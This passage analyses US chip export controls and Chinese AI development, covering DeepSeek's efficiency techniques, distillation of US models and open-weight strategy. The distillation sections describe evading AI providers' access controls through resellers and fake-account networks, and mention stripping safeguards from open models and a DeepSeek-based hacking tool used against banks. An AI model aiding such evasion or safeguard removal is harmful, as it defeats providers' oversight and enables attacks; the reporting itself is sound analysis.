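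Some members of Congress want to use the chips themselves to help enforce export controls. The Chip Security Act, one of several bills listed by the American Action Forum, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method is for a trusted server to send the chip a message and time its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore.

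A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because network congestion can also cause a delay. Inspectors would still have to visit data centers, but they would know which to visit first. The method would have helped to find Megaspeed's missing chips. It would not help with renting, because it locates only the chip, and a chip in Malaysia can have a user in Beijing.

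## Training and running models with less computing power

Chinese developers can get more out of each chip by changing how they train and run their models. The best-documented example is V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024 and used as the base for R1 a month later. V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

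DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips in the same server. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that DeepSeek designed a network for up to 16,384 chips but installed just over two thousand because of "policy and regulatory constraints". DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote the paper.

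### How V3 saved computing power

Most of the saving came from a design called a mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of the model for each token (a piece of text that the model reads or writes). Most of V3's layers contain 256 small networks, the experts, plus one that processes every token. A router scores the 256 experts for each token and picks eight. V3 therefore has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training took about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 394 billion for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Those two models took more because they use all their parameters for every token.

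If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually prevented this by adding a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, which could make the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small adjustment to each expert's score that affected only the router's choice. After every training step, it lowered the adjustment for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

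V3 also needs less memory for the text it is processing. For every token, a language model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, so that it can refer back to the token without processing the whole text again. These make up the KV cache, which grows with the text and which the chip has to read to generate each new token. DeepSeek compresses the keys and values into one much shorter list and trains the model to use that list. V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token, while Llama 3.1 405B stores 516. For a text of 128,000 tokens, V3's cache takes up 9 gigabytes and Llama's takes up 66, on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

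DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles a chip's speed compared with 16-bit ones. But an 8-bit number can take only 256 different values. If one number in a table is unusually large, the scale must widen to include it, and the small numbers all round to nearly the same value. DeepSeek gave every group of 128 numbers its own scale (for the parameters, every block of 128 by 128), so an outlier reduces precision only within its own group.

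DeepSeek found that the H800 chip kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in a test with sums of 4,096 products. DeepSeek fixed this by moving the running total to more precise parts of the chip after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit arithmetic.

The slow links were harder to work around, and the mixture-of-experts design made them a bigger problem. A token's eight experts may sit on eight different servers, and data moves between them at only 50 gigabytes per second per chip. If DeepSeek had not addressed this, V3's chips would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating. DeepSeek therefore limited the router to experts on at most four servers per token. Each token crosses the slow network once per server, and the chips there pass it on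 over their faster internal links. This halves the worst-case traffic between servers.

DeepSeek hid most of the remaining delay with a schedule called DualPipe. It feeds batches of data into the model from both ends, so a chip can calculate with one batch while it sends and receives data for another. DualPipe requires a second copy of the parameters in memory. DeepSeek also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks, or 15%, for communication. It avoided splitting single calculations across several chips during training, a common technique that needs the fast links Nvidia had removed.

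| Method in V3 | Limit it eased | Would H100s have had the same limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Total arithmetic from about 2,000 chips | Yes, with the same number of chips |
| Compressed KV cache | Memory size and bandwidth | Yes |
| 8-bit training | Arithmetic speed, memory | Yes |
| Restricted routing and DualPipe | Data transfer between chips | Yes, but less severely |

Only the methods in the last row address something Nvidia changed for China, and even they aren't purely a response to the H800, because H100 clusters usually have the same 50-gigabyte-per-second links between servers.

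### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek used 2.664 million chip-hours for V3's main training, 119,000 to extend the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000 for post-training. The total is 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which puts the cost at $5.576 million.

These numbers are plausible, although some people doubted them. V3's main training used 14.8 trillion tokens at 250 billion operations each, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations in total. Each chip therefore averaged about 386 trillion operations per second, which is 39% of the H800's peak at 16 bits and 20% of its peak at 8 bits. Meta reported almost the same speed per chip, 390 trillion operations per second, when it trained its largest Llama 4 model with 8-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek would not have needed a large hidden cluster to complete this run in the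 time it reported.

The figure covers only the final run, though. DeepSeek excluded its earlier research and its trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data, which together often take more computing power than the final run. It also left out the cost of staff and of the R1-series model that supplied V3 with examples of reasoning. The figure also assumes, for accounting purposes, that the chips were rented. Buying the chips alone would have cost $51 million at $25,000 each.

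V3's final training run can be fairly compared with that of Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million hours on H100s, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). V3 matched or beat Llama's performance. At $2 an hour, Llama's run would have cost $62 million, 11 times as much as V3's. Both models read about 15 trillion tokens, but Llama needed nearly ten times as many operations per token, so V3's mixture of experts accounts for most of the difference. The saving is still impressive, but much smaller than the one suggested by comparing $5.6 million with the billions that American companies spend on computing each year.

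### The growing cost of running models

A developer pays once to train a model but pays to run it every time someone uses it. The cost of running models has grown quickly since late 2024. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and an agent may read documents, write code and call other programs for hours.

Running models has also become a larger part of training them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that score well. Generating those attempts is the same kind of work as answering users. DeepSeek's post-training of V3 took 0.2% as many chip-hours as the main training. For V3.2, released a year later, the figure was above 10%, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

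A chip generating text for one user spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. DeepSeek therefore trained V3 to predict an extra token ahead, which the model checks while it produces the next token. Zhao and colleagues found that these predictions were right 80% to 90% of the time, so V3 generated text about 1.8 times as fast.

Attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to each other, ordinarily compares each new token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. DeepSeek's V3.2 model reduces this work with sparse attention. A small, fast component called an indexer scores all the earlier tokens, and the main attention uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores, or about one in 62 at the end of a 128,000-token text. The indexer's own work still quadruples when the text doubles in length, but each of its comparisons takes far less computation.

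DeepSeek added sparse attention to a model it already had. This took 946 billion tokens of extra training, about 6% as many as V3 was trained on, and DeepSeek saw no substantial loss in quality.

DeepSeek's next generation, V4, came out in April 2026 and can handle a million tokens of context. In some layers, V4 merges the stored entries of neighbouring tokens and then picks the most relevant merged entries. In others, it compresses the entries much more heavily and uses all of them. With a million tokens of context, the larger V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the KV cache that V3.2 needs (*DeepSeek-V4* (2026)). The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of the arithmetic and 7% of the cache. These savings depend heavily on context length, and on a short question V4-Pro probably needs more arithmetic than V3.2 because it uses 49 billion parameters per token instead of 37 billion.

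V4.1-Flash followed in September. It has 40 layers, and the upper 20 take their stored keys and values from the output of the lower 20. Most of a prompt can therefore skip the upper half, and the model uses only 8 billion parameters to process each prompt token and 16 billion to generate each new one. Several layers also share one KV cache, which V4.1-Flash stores mainly in 4-bit numbers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the cache takes up 890 bytes per token, a quarter of what V4-Flash needed. At that size, a million tokens take up less than a gigabyte, while V3's design would have needed 70 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of an H800.

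A smaller KV cache is especially useful in China, where high-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's output, but it doesn't help with every task. DeepSeek acknowledges that V4.1-Flash trails much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. TNW's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reports that the model scores 36.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, against 56.3 for Anthropic's Opus 5. V3.2 had the same weakness, which DeepSeek attributed to using less computing power in training. Knowledge seems harder than reasoning to acquire with limited computing power, perhaps because a model has to store it.

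A low price per token can also be misleading if a model needs more tokens. On problems from the programming site Codeforces, DeepSeek's V3.2 wrote an average of 42,000 tokens per problem, while Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote 22,000 and scored higher. A version of V3.2 that DeepSeek allowed to reason for longer almost matched Gemini's score, but it used 77,000. If that version costs a fifth as much per token as Gemini and writes three and a half times as many, it saves the user only 30%.

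### Efficient models still run short of chips

The launch of DeepSeek's V4 showed how much chip supply still mattered. V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million tokens of output, compared with $30 for OpenAI and $25 for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Yet it cost about 12 times as much as V4-Flash, and DeepSeek attributed the difference to "constraints in high-end compute capacity". The company warned that access would be limited until Huawei shipped more Ascend 950s, and announced a month later that a 75% price cut on V4-Pro would be permanent, as ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut on flagship V4‑Pro* reports.

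In September, DeepSeek (2026) announced that it would phase out V4-Pro and move its users to V4.1-Flash, which it considered better, faster and cheaper to run. To spread demand, DeepSeek still charges twice as much at busy times as at quiet ones. A company with plenty of spare chips would have less reason to do that, although many services outside AI also charge more at busy times.

DeepSeek's efficient models also run much better on better hardware. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast V3 could generate text if the only limit were the time its experts needed to exchange data. The maximum was 67 tokens per second with the links DeepSeek had between servers, and about 1,200 with those inside Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips. These are theoretical limits, and real systems would be slower because they also have to do the calculations. Nvidia reports that V4-Pro delivers 30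 times as much performance per watt on the GB200 NVL72 as on the H200 when generating text at similar speeds for each user. Nvidia has an interest in a comparison that favours its newest product, but if it is even roughly right, DeepSeek's work is worth more to an American cloud company running V4-Pro than to most Chinese ones.

New designs also take engineering time to support. SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia's own program for running models worked badly with V4 at first, and its staff had to repair part of the code themselves. AMD's software needed weeks of improvement. A developer that changes its architecture every few months has to repeat this work on each kind of chip it uses.

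### Spending the savings on larger models

Chinese developers have mostly used their efficiency gains to build better models rather than to use less computing power. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. V4-Pro's main training used 33 trillion tokens, so it took about 10²⁵ operations, almost three times as many as V3's.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, has gone furthest in this direction. Its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) attributes a 2.5-fold improvement in "overall scaling efficiency" over its predecessor to this sparser design, a new kind of attention, new connections between layers, and better training methods and data. The new attention layers keep a fixed-size summary of the text and update it with each token, so they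 need no more memory for a long text than for a short one.

K3 still takes a lot of computing power to run. It uses 104 billion parameters per token (*Kimi K3*, 2026), compared with 32 billion for K2, released a year earlier (*Kimi K2*, 2025). If both models were trained on the same number of tokens, K3's training took more than three times as many operations. Moonshot stores most of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters as 4-bit numbers, but the parameters alone still take up about 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 18 H800s. The company recommends running K3 on systems of at least 64 linked chips.

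Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, more than four times what DeepSeek charged for V4-Pro at launch. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts K3 with R1 because both came close to the best American models but only R1 was cheap.

### Did the shortage of chips cause these advances?

In DeepSeek's own account, Zhao and colleagues describe the H800's slower links as a significant challenge and explain how the company designed V3 around them. They also attribute the cluster's small size to regulation. With ten times as many H100s, DeepSeek might not have written its own communication software.

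Liang said in 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", a remark that *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes. In the same interview, he estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, with weaker data contributing as much to the gap as weaker model designs and training methods. This gap gave DeepSeek a reason to work on efficiency regardless of its chip supply.

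Most of the basic ideas are also older than the controls or came from elsewhere:

| Idea | Earlier work |
|---|---|
| Mixture of experts for language models | Google, 2017 and 2021 |
| Shrinking the KV cache by sharing keys and values | Google, 2019 |
| Sparse attention | OpenAI, 2019; Google, 2020 |
| 8-bit training | Nvidia and others, 2022 |
| Predicting several tokens at once | Meta, 2024 |
| Sharing one KV cache between layers (V4.1-Flash) | Microsoft and Tsinghua University, 2024 |

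DeepSeek cites most of this work in its reports, and *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the early papers on sparse attention among many later variants. V4 and the Kimi models also use versions of Muon, a method of adjusting a model's parameters that Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024. DeepSeek was often the first to show that an existing idea worked at a larger scale. For example, Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time, but Zhao and colleagues knew of no large open model that had used it before V3. DeepSeek's compressed KV cache and DualPipe are more original.

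American companies were working on the same techniques with far more chips. Google disclosed in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 was a mixture of experts. Meta used that design and 8-bit training for Llama 4, released in April 2025. That was four months after V3, so Meta had probably begun the work before it saw DeepSeek's results. OpenAI's open-weight models of August 2025 were also mixtures of experts and stored most of their parameters in about 4 bits each. Ideas have also spread from China to the United States. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), from the American developer Arcee, cites Moonshot's papers on K2 and on Moonshot's new attention method, though a citation doesn't prove that Arcee used either.

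In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80%. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that OpenAI attributed the cut to efficiency gains, including code that its own GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised. Moonshot likewise had an early version of K3 do most of the optimisation of its low-level code. If models increasingly do this work, the developer with the best model and the most chips to run it on will also have an advantage in efficiency research.

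AI companies can run short of computing power even without export controls. Fortune reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised prices and limited use by April 2026 because demand was growing so fast. Memory is also a general constraint. Zhao and colleagues estimate that models' memory needs grow more than tenfold a year, while the fast memory on each chip grows by less than 50%.

If scarcity had made Chinese developers unusually inventive, their models should also have gained efficiency faster than the normal trend. Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 was roughly in line with the existing fall in costs. His claim needs checking because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he supports export controls. The table compares four pairs of models with the older estimate of threefold progress a year and Epoch AI's newer best guess of tenfold.

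| Newer model | Compared with | Months between them | Reduction in training operations | Reduction expected from the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | 5 | 10-fold | 1.6- to 2.6-fold |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 1.9-fold | 1.3- to 1.8-fold |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | 2.2-fold | 1.6- to 2.6-fold |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi K2 | 12 | 2.5-fold | 3- to 10-fold |

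The first three reductions are rough estimates based on model size and the number of training tokens, and the last is Moonshot's own figure. Only the comparison with Llama is far above the trend, and Llama is a poor baseline because Meta deliberately chose a conventional design that is easier to train reliably than a mixture of experts. V3 is clearly better than Qwen2.5-72B, so the second row understates DeepSeek's progress. The V4.1-Flash comparison uses base models, before post-training. DeepSeek found V4.1-Flash about equal to V4-Pro or slightly better at that stage, and credited improved data for part of the gain. Moonshot's figure for K3 is below even the slower trend, but it probably leaves out gains from reinforcement learning.

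Four comparisons can't settle the question, especially when the trend is so uncertain, but they make it hard to argue that the controls set off a burst of progress that would not otherwise have happened. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that the shortage influenced which problems DeepSeek worked on, particularly slow links and memory. Some of that work only made up for what Nvidia had removed, and an engineer with H100s could have left more of each chip free for calculation.

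DeepSeek and Moonshot have published most of these methods, so American developers can use them too, and gains that both sides share don't narrow the gap in computing power. It is harder to tell what Chinese developers have learned from American ones, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely disclose how many operations their best models take to train or how they run them so cheaply. This difference in disclosure may be part of the reason Chinese efficiency looks exceptional.

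## Open models and training on rivals' outputs

AI developers learn from each other's models as well as from published research. A company can distil a rival's model by training its own model on the rival's answers. It can also release its model as open weights, so that others can run and improve it on their own chips. Chinese companies do both on a large scale, and neither takes nearly as much computing power as the leading American companies have.

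### How distillation works

In textbook distillation, a weaker model (the student) is trained on the probabilities that a stronger model (the teacher) assigns to every possible next token, so it learns from the plausible alternatives as well as the chosen token. Companies that sell access to closed models mostly hide these probabilities, so a rival has to work from text. It sends the teacher many prompts, discards the bad answers, and trains the student to reproduce the good ones token by token. The rival may also use the teacher to grade the student's answers or write new tasks for the student to practise on.

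Training on a stronger model's outputs takes less computation than discovering a skill through reinforcement learning. A model that solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts has to make about a thousand attempts to produce one solution it can learn from, while a model that can already solve the problem supplies the solution in one answer. DeepSeek compared the two methods in its 2025 paper on R1, using a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model solved 47% of the problems in a US mathematics competition after a long course of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when DeepSeek instead trained it on 800,000 examples prepared with R1. However, DeepSeek had to train R1 first, and it concluded that advancing the frontier would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

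Distillation works best on the skills the examples cover. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, a 2023 paper by Berkeley researchers, found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style well enough to impress human raters but barely improved on tasks missing from the examples. The student model needs to get most of its knowledge beforehand, from its main training.

Chinese researchers have described their use of American models quite openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), carried by AsiaOne. In one paper from November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's own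 researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer said this approach appeals to companies short of chips because they pay for a difficult answer once and can train on it repeatedly. The Shanghai team warned that developers who rely too much on distillation could be left waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers were also training defence systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

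### What the American companies and agencies allege

OpenAI began raising concerns privately shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026). In a February 2026 memo to a House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American research and reported "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences. According to The News, OpenAI had linked some of the accounts involved to DeepSeek employees. Just Security traces the suspicions to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people thought to be connected with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface.

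Anthropic gave much more detail later that February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company does not sell access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the developers went through resellers with large networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic looked for prompts that arrived tens of thousands of times with small variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill. It then used IP addresses and other data attached to the requests to identify the senders.

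Anthropic traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched data from others to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It also detected a still-active campaign by a third developer, MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | When Anthropic reported them |
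|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba, April to June 2026 | Nearly 29 million | June 2026 |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million | September 2026 |

*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter to US senators that contains the first Alibaba figure. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026) reports the second figure and a total of nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns. The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they should not be added together. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in the same September report that one of the distillation cases involved its most capable class of models, Fable and Mythos.

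In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published on 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies allege that distillation is "the critical core" of how these companies develop models. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data.

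Some of the dates in the advisory conflict. The agencies say DeepSeek used a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But V3 and R1 were out by January 2025, before most of the listed models existed, and two of those models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025. The agencies may have meant later versions, such as V3.2, but then the list is irrelevant to the $5.6 million cost, which was for the original V3.

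Paying for the data would not have changed that cost much either. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would cost about $7,500 if each produced 2,000 tokens, at Anthropic's April 2026 price of $25 per million tokens. A distiller saves mostly by avoiding the far larger amount that the American company spent on building the teacher model.

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. When the White House made a similar one in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In September, the Commerce Ministry said the charge had no basis in fact or law, as Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports. Chinese officials took a softer line in private talks in Chengdu in July, according to AsiaOne. They defended distillation as a standard technique and told their American counterparts they were open to acting against intellectual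 property theft, but made no firm commitments.

They are right that distillation is standard. Anthropic calls it "widely used and legitimate", and American developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing ones. But the defence doesn't address the fake accounts. Fortune (2026) describes an unsettled argument about where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins, and a Chinese company could well commit fraud while using a normal industry technique.

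### How much of the catching up it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would come to about 300 billion tokens, or about 1% of the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used in the main training of V4-Pro. Distillation on this scale can't replace that stage, in which a model learns most of what it knows. But it is a large amount of material for the later stages, with nearly 200 times as many examples as DeepSeek used in its experiment with R1. Anthropic reports that the campaigns concentrated on coding, the use of software tools and reasoning, so distillation probably helped most with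 those skills.

MiniMax sent Claude nearly 90 times as many requests as DeepSeek did, but shows no sign of a comparable lead over DeepSeek. This is weak evidence that training on rivals' outputs isn't the main reason for Chinese progress, since Anthropic can count only the campaigns it detected and DeepSeek may have relied more on other companies' models. Still, the official's claim goes further than the published evidence. Settling it would require training the same model with and without the American data, which only the Chinese developers can do.

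Anthropic's support for export controls gives it another reason to stress distillation. It argues that people wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed, and that distillation strengthens the case for them because extracting and using data on this scale also takes advanced chips. Some uses of the data do require substantial computing power. A student model needs expensive main training before it can learn much from a teacher model, and reinforcement learning on tasks written by the teacher can take a lot of computing power.

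Training directly on the answers takes very little computing power, though. Training a model the size of V4-Pro on 300 billion tokens would require about 9 × 10²² operations, which 760 H100s could perform in three and a half days at 40% of peak speed. A Chinese company can still rent that many chips abroad under the November 2026 rule.

Blocking the accounts may therefore do more than restricting chips. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued in April that companies that build on distillation will have fragile foundations once American developers learn to detect it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The three agencies suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. Paying customers mistaken for distillers would also get worse answers.

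Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, expects these efforts to fail. The figures so far support that view, since Anthropic announced stronger defences in February but reported a far larger campaign by September. Some of the increase may only reflect better detection.

### Why a developer short of chips gives its models away

A company has to provide the chips for every user of a closed model, but if it publishes the weights, users provide the chips. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and write some 250,000 summaries of customer support cases, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Alibaba provides none of the chips for this work. Publishing weights lets a developer like DeepSeek, which has had to limit access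 to its own service for lack of chips, reach customers it could not otherwise serve.

Outside developers also improve open models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 189 official American and Chinese open models with 1,792 versions that other developers had adapted from open models. In every size class, the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests, with the largest gains among small models. The original developer can study these versions and adopt what works without using its own computing power on the experiments. The comparison somewhat overstates the outside developers' improvements, because when many people adapt a model and submit it to the same public test, the best score partly reflects luck and practice for that test.

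The drawback of giving a model away is that its developer earns less to spend on chips, and competitors can offer the same model at a lower price. Airbnb and DoorDash, the food delivery company, told Congress that they had paid Chinese developers nothing. In a report on Chinese models in American companies, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China attribute the developers' ability to bear heavy losses to state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing.

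The two committees see a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy wrote of combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Commerce Secretary Lutnick had much the same hope for the H20. Such dependence may be harder to create with open models, because a customer who already has the weights doesn't need the supplier's permission to keep using them.

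Developers also have ordinary commercial motives for publishing open models. A little-known developer can attract users and engineers with a good one, and Meta published Llama even though it had no shortage of chips.

### Did export controls push China towards openness?

Jin and colleagues studied whether American restrictions made Chinese developers more interested in open models. They counted how often people "forked" projects, or copied them to their own accounts, on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The study covers the weeks around four US policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the export control changes of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. It compares language-model projects with other projects, and forking by Chinese developers with forking by American ones.

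After the events, weekly copies per language-model project rose by 0.143 in the Chinese group, or one extra copy every seven weeks, and by 0.012 in the American group, or one about every year and a half. The difference was greatest around the export controls that directly limited access to advanced chips.

These results show an association but can't establish that the controls caused it, partly because other events happened at the same time. DeepSeek published V3 just over three weeks after the December 2024 controls, within the study's five-week window, and a popular new model leads developers to copy related projects with or without new controls. The baseline is also a problem, because the study measures each change against the week before the event, and in 2022 that week fell during China's national holiday, when many programmers were presumably away from work. The comparison with other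 kinds of projects should correct for the holiday if it affected both kinds equally, but the figures of 0.143 and 0.012 do not include that correction.

The Chinese share of the copying is also uncertain. Jin and colleagues inferred each developer's location from the time of day, assigning 18 hours to China and the other six to the United States. If the times are in UTC, as in GitHub's public archive, the Chinese group includes the whole working day in Europe and India and the morning on the American east coast. If copying were spread evenly over the day, a worldwide surge of interest would look three times as large in the Chinese group as in the American one. The measured rise was 12 times as large, so the uneven split probably doesn't explain all of the difference, but the true difference between the countries could be well below what the study reports.

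In the second part of their study, Jin and colleagues found that after the controls of October 2022, China gained on the United States in the number of papers about compressing models, running them efficiently, adapting them with little training, and using them on small devices. They interpret this as a shift in emphasis towards methods that need less computing power. But they compared numbers of papers, and China's AI research output as a whole was growing quickly. If China's papers on every subject triple while America's double, China gains on the United States in efficiency papers even if no researcher has changed subject. Comparing the share of each country's AI papers that are about efficiency would be more informative.

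China also had an open-source policy before the controls. Its 2021 five-year plan promoted open-source communities and the sharing of software, hardware designs and data. The controls may well have strengthened the case for this policy, since open models protect Chinese companies against losing access to foreign models.

### Who uses Chinese models

Nobody knows what share of American companies use Chinese models. In a report published by their Republican chairmen on 20 November 2026, the two House committees concluded that use was already wide but hard to track, because anyone can download, adapt and rename a model. Their detailed evidence comes from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the uses.

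According to IANS, DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000. It estimated that it could switch away from most of them, but that replacing one that was built into a larger system could take six months. The chairmen compare the situation to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion program to remove. A model on an American server is much easier to replace than a network of radio towers, and six months for the hardest case doesn't suggest that the companies would struggle to switch. The comparison is more useful for showing that models can be harder to trace. An inspector can find a Huawei antenna, but a company may not know that a product it bought contains an adapted version of Qwen.

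The committees concede that the companies had good reasons. The models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and American developers offer no open model that competes on both price and performance. Chinese experts quoted in the state-run newspaper Global Times (*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash*, 2026) called the inquiry political and predicted that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Although these experts have an obvious interest in that argument, the models do cost less.

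Other evidence suggests wide use but does not measure it well. Jin and colleagues found that American researchers mention Chinese open models in their papers about as often as Chinese researchers do. American patents hardly mention them, which Jin and colleagues attribute mainly to legal and political caution. Publication delays may also partly explain this. The US patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing, so patents that rely on DeepSeek's models of early 2025 only began to appear in mid-2026.

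The best figures for the rest of the world are a year old and cover only downloads. Researchers from MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face found in November 2025 that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads of new open models over the previous year, slightly more than American developers. Downloads don't show what people did with the models, or in which country. Singapore's decision to build its national model on Qwen is firmer evidence, but it shows only one government's choice.

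### What chip controls can still do

Once a developer has published a model's weights, no export rule can take them back. How much this weakens the controls depends on what people want to do with the model.

Running an open model for a single company takes few chips. If Airbnb's assistant writes 500 tokens in each of its 80,000 daily exchanges, it produces about 460 tokens per second on average. That is a quarter of the rate SemiAnalysis measured on one Nvidia chip with the slower of two programs. Even Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, can run on the 64 linked chips that Moonshot recommends. A smuggler could supply that many in eight servers, and a Chinese company could legally rent ten times as many in Malaysia.

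Chinese open models are already capable enough to do harm. The House committees report that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026 with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. They also cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open model could write complete software attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which five months earlier had been considered too dangerous for general release. Users can remove the safeguards from such a model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Zhipu built the model while it was on the U.S. Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology.

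Widespread use takes far more hardware. If ten million people each had an agent that wrote 100,000 tokens a day, they would need roughly 1,300 to 6,000 Nvidia chips running at full capacity around the clock, at the speeds SemiAnalysis measured. A larger model, longer documents or uneven demand would raise the number. A country short of chips can download the same model as everyone else but can't give as many people access to it.

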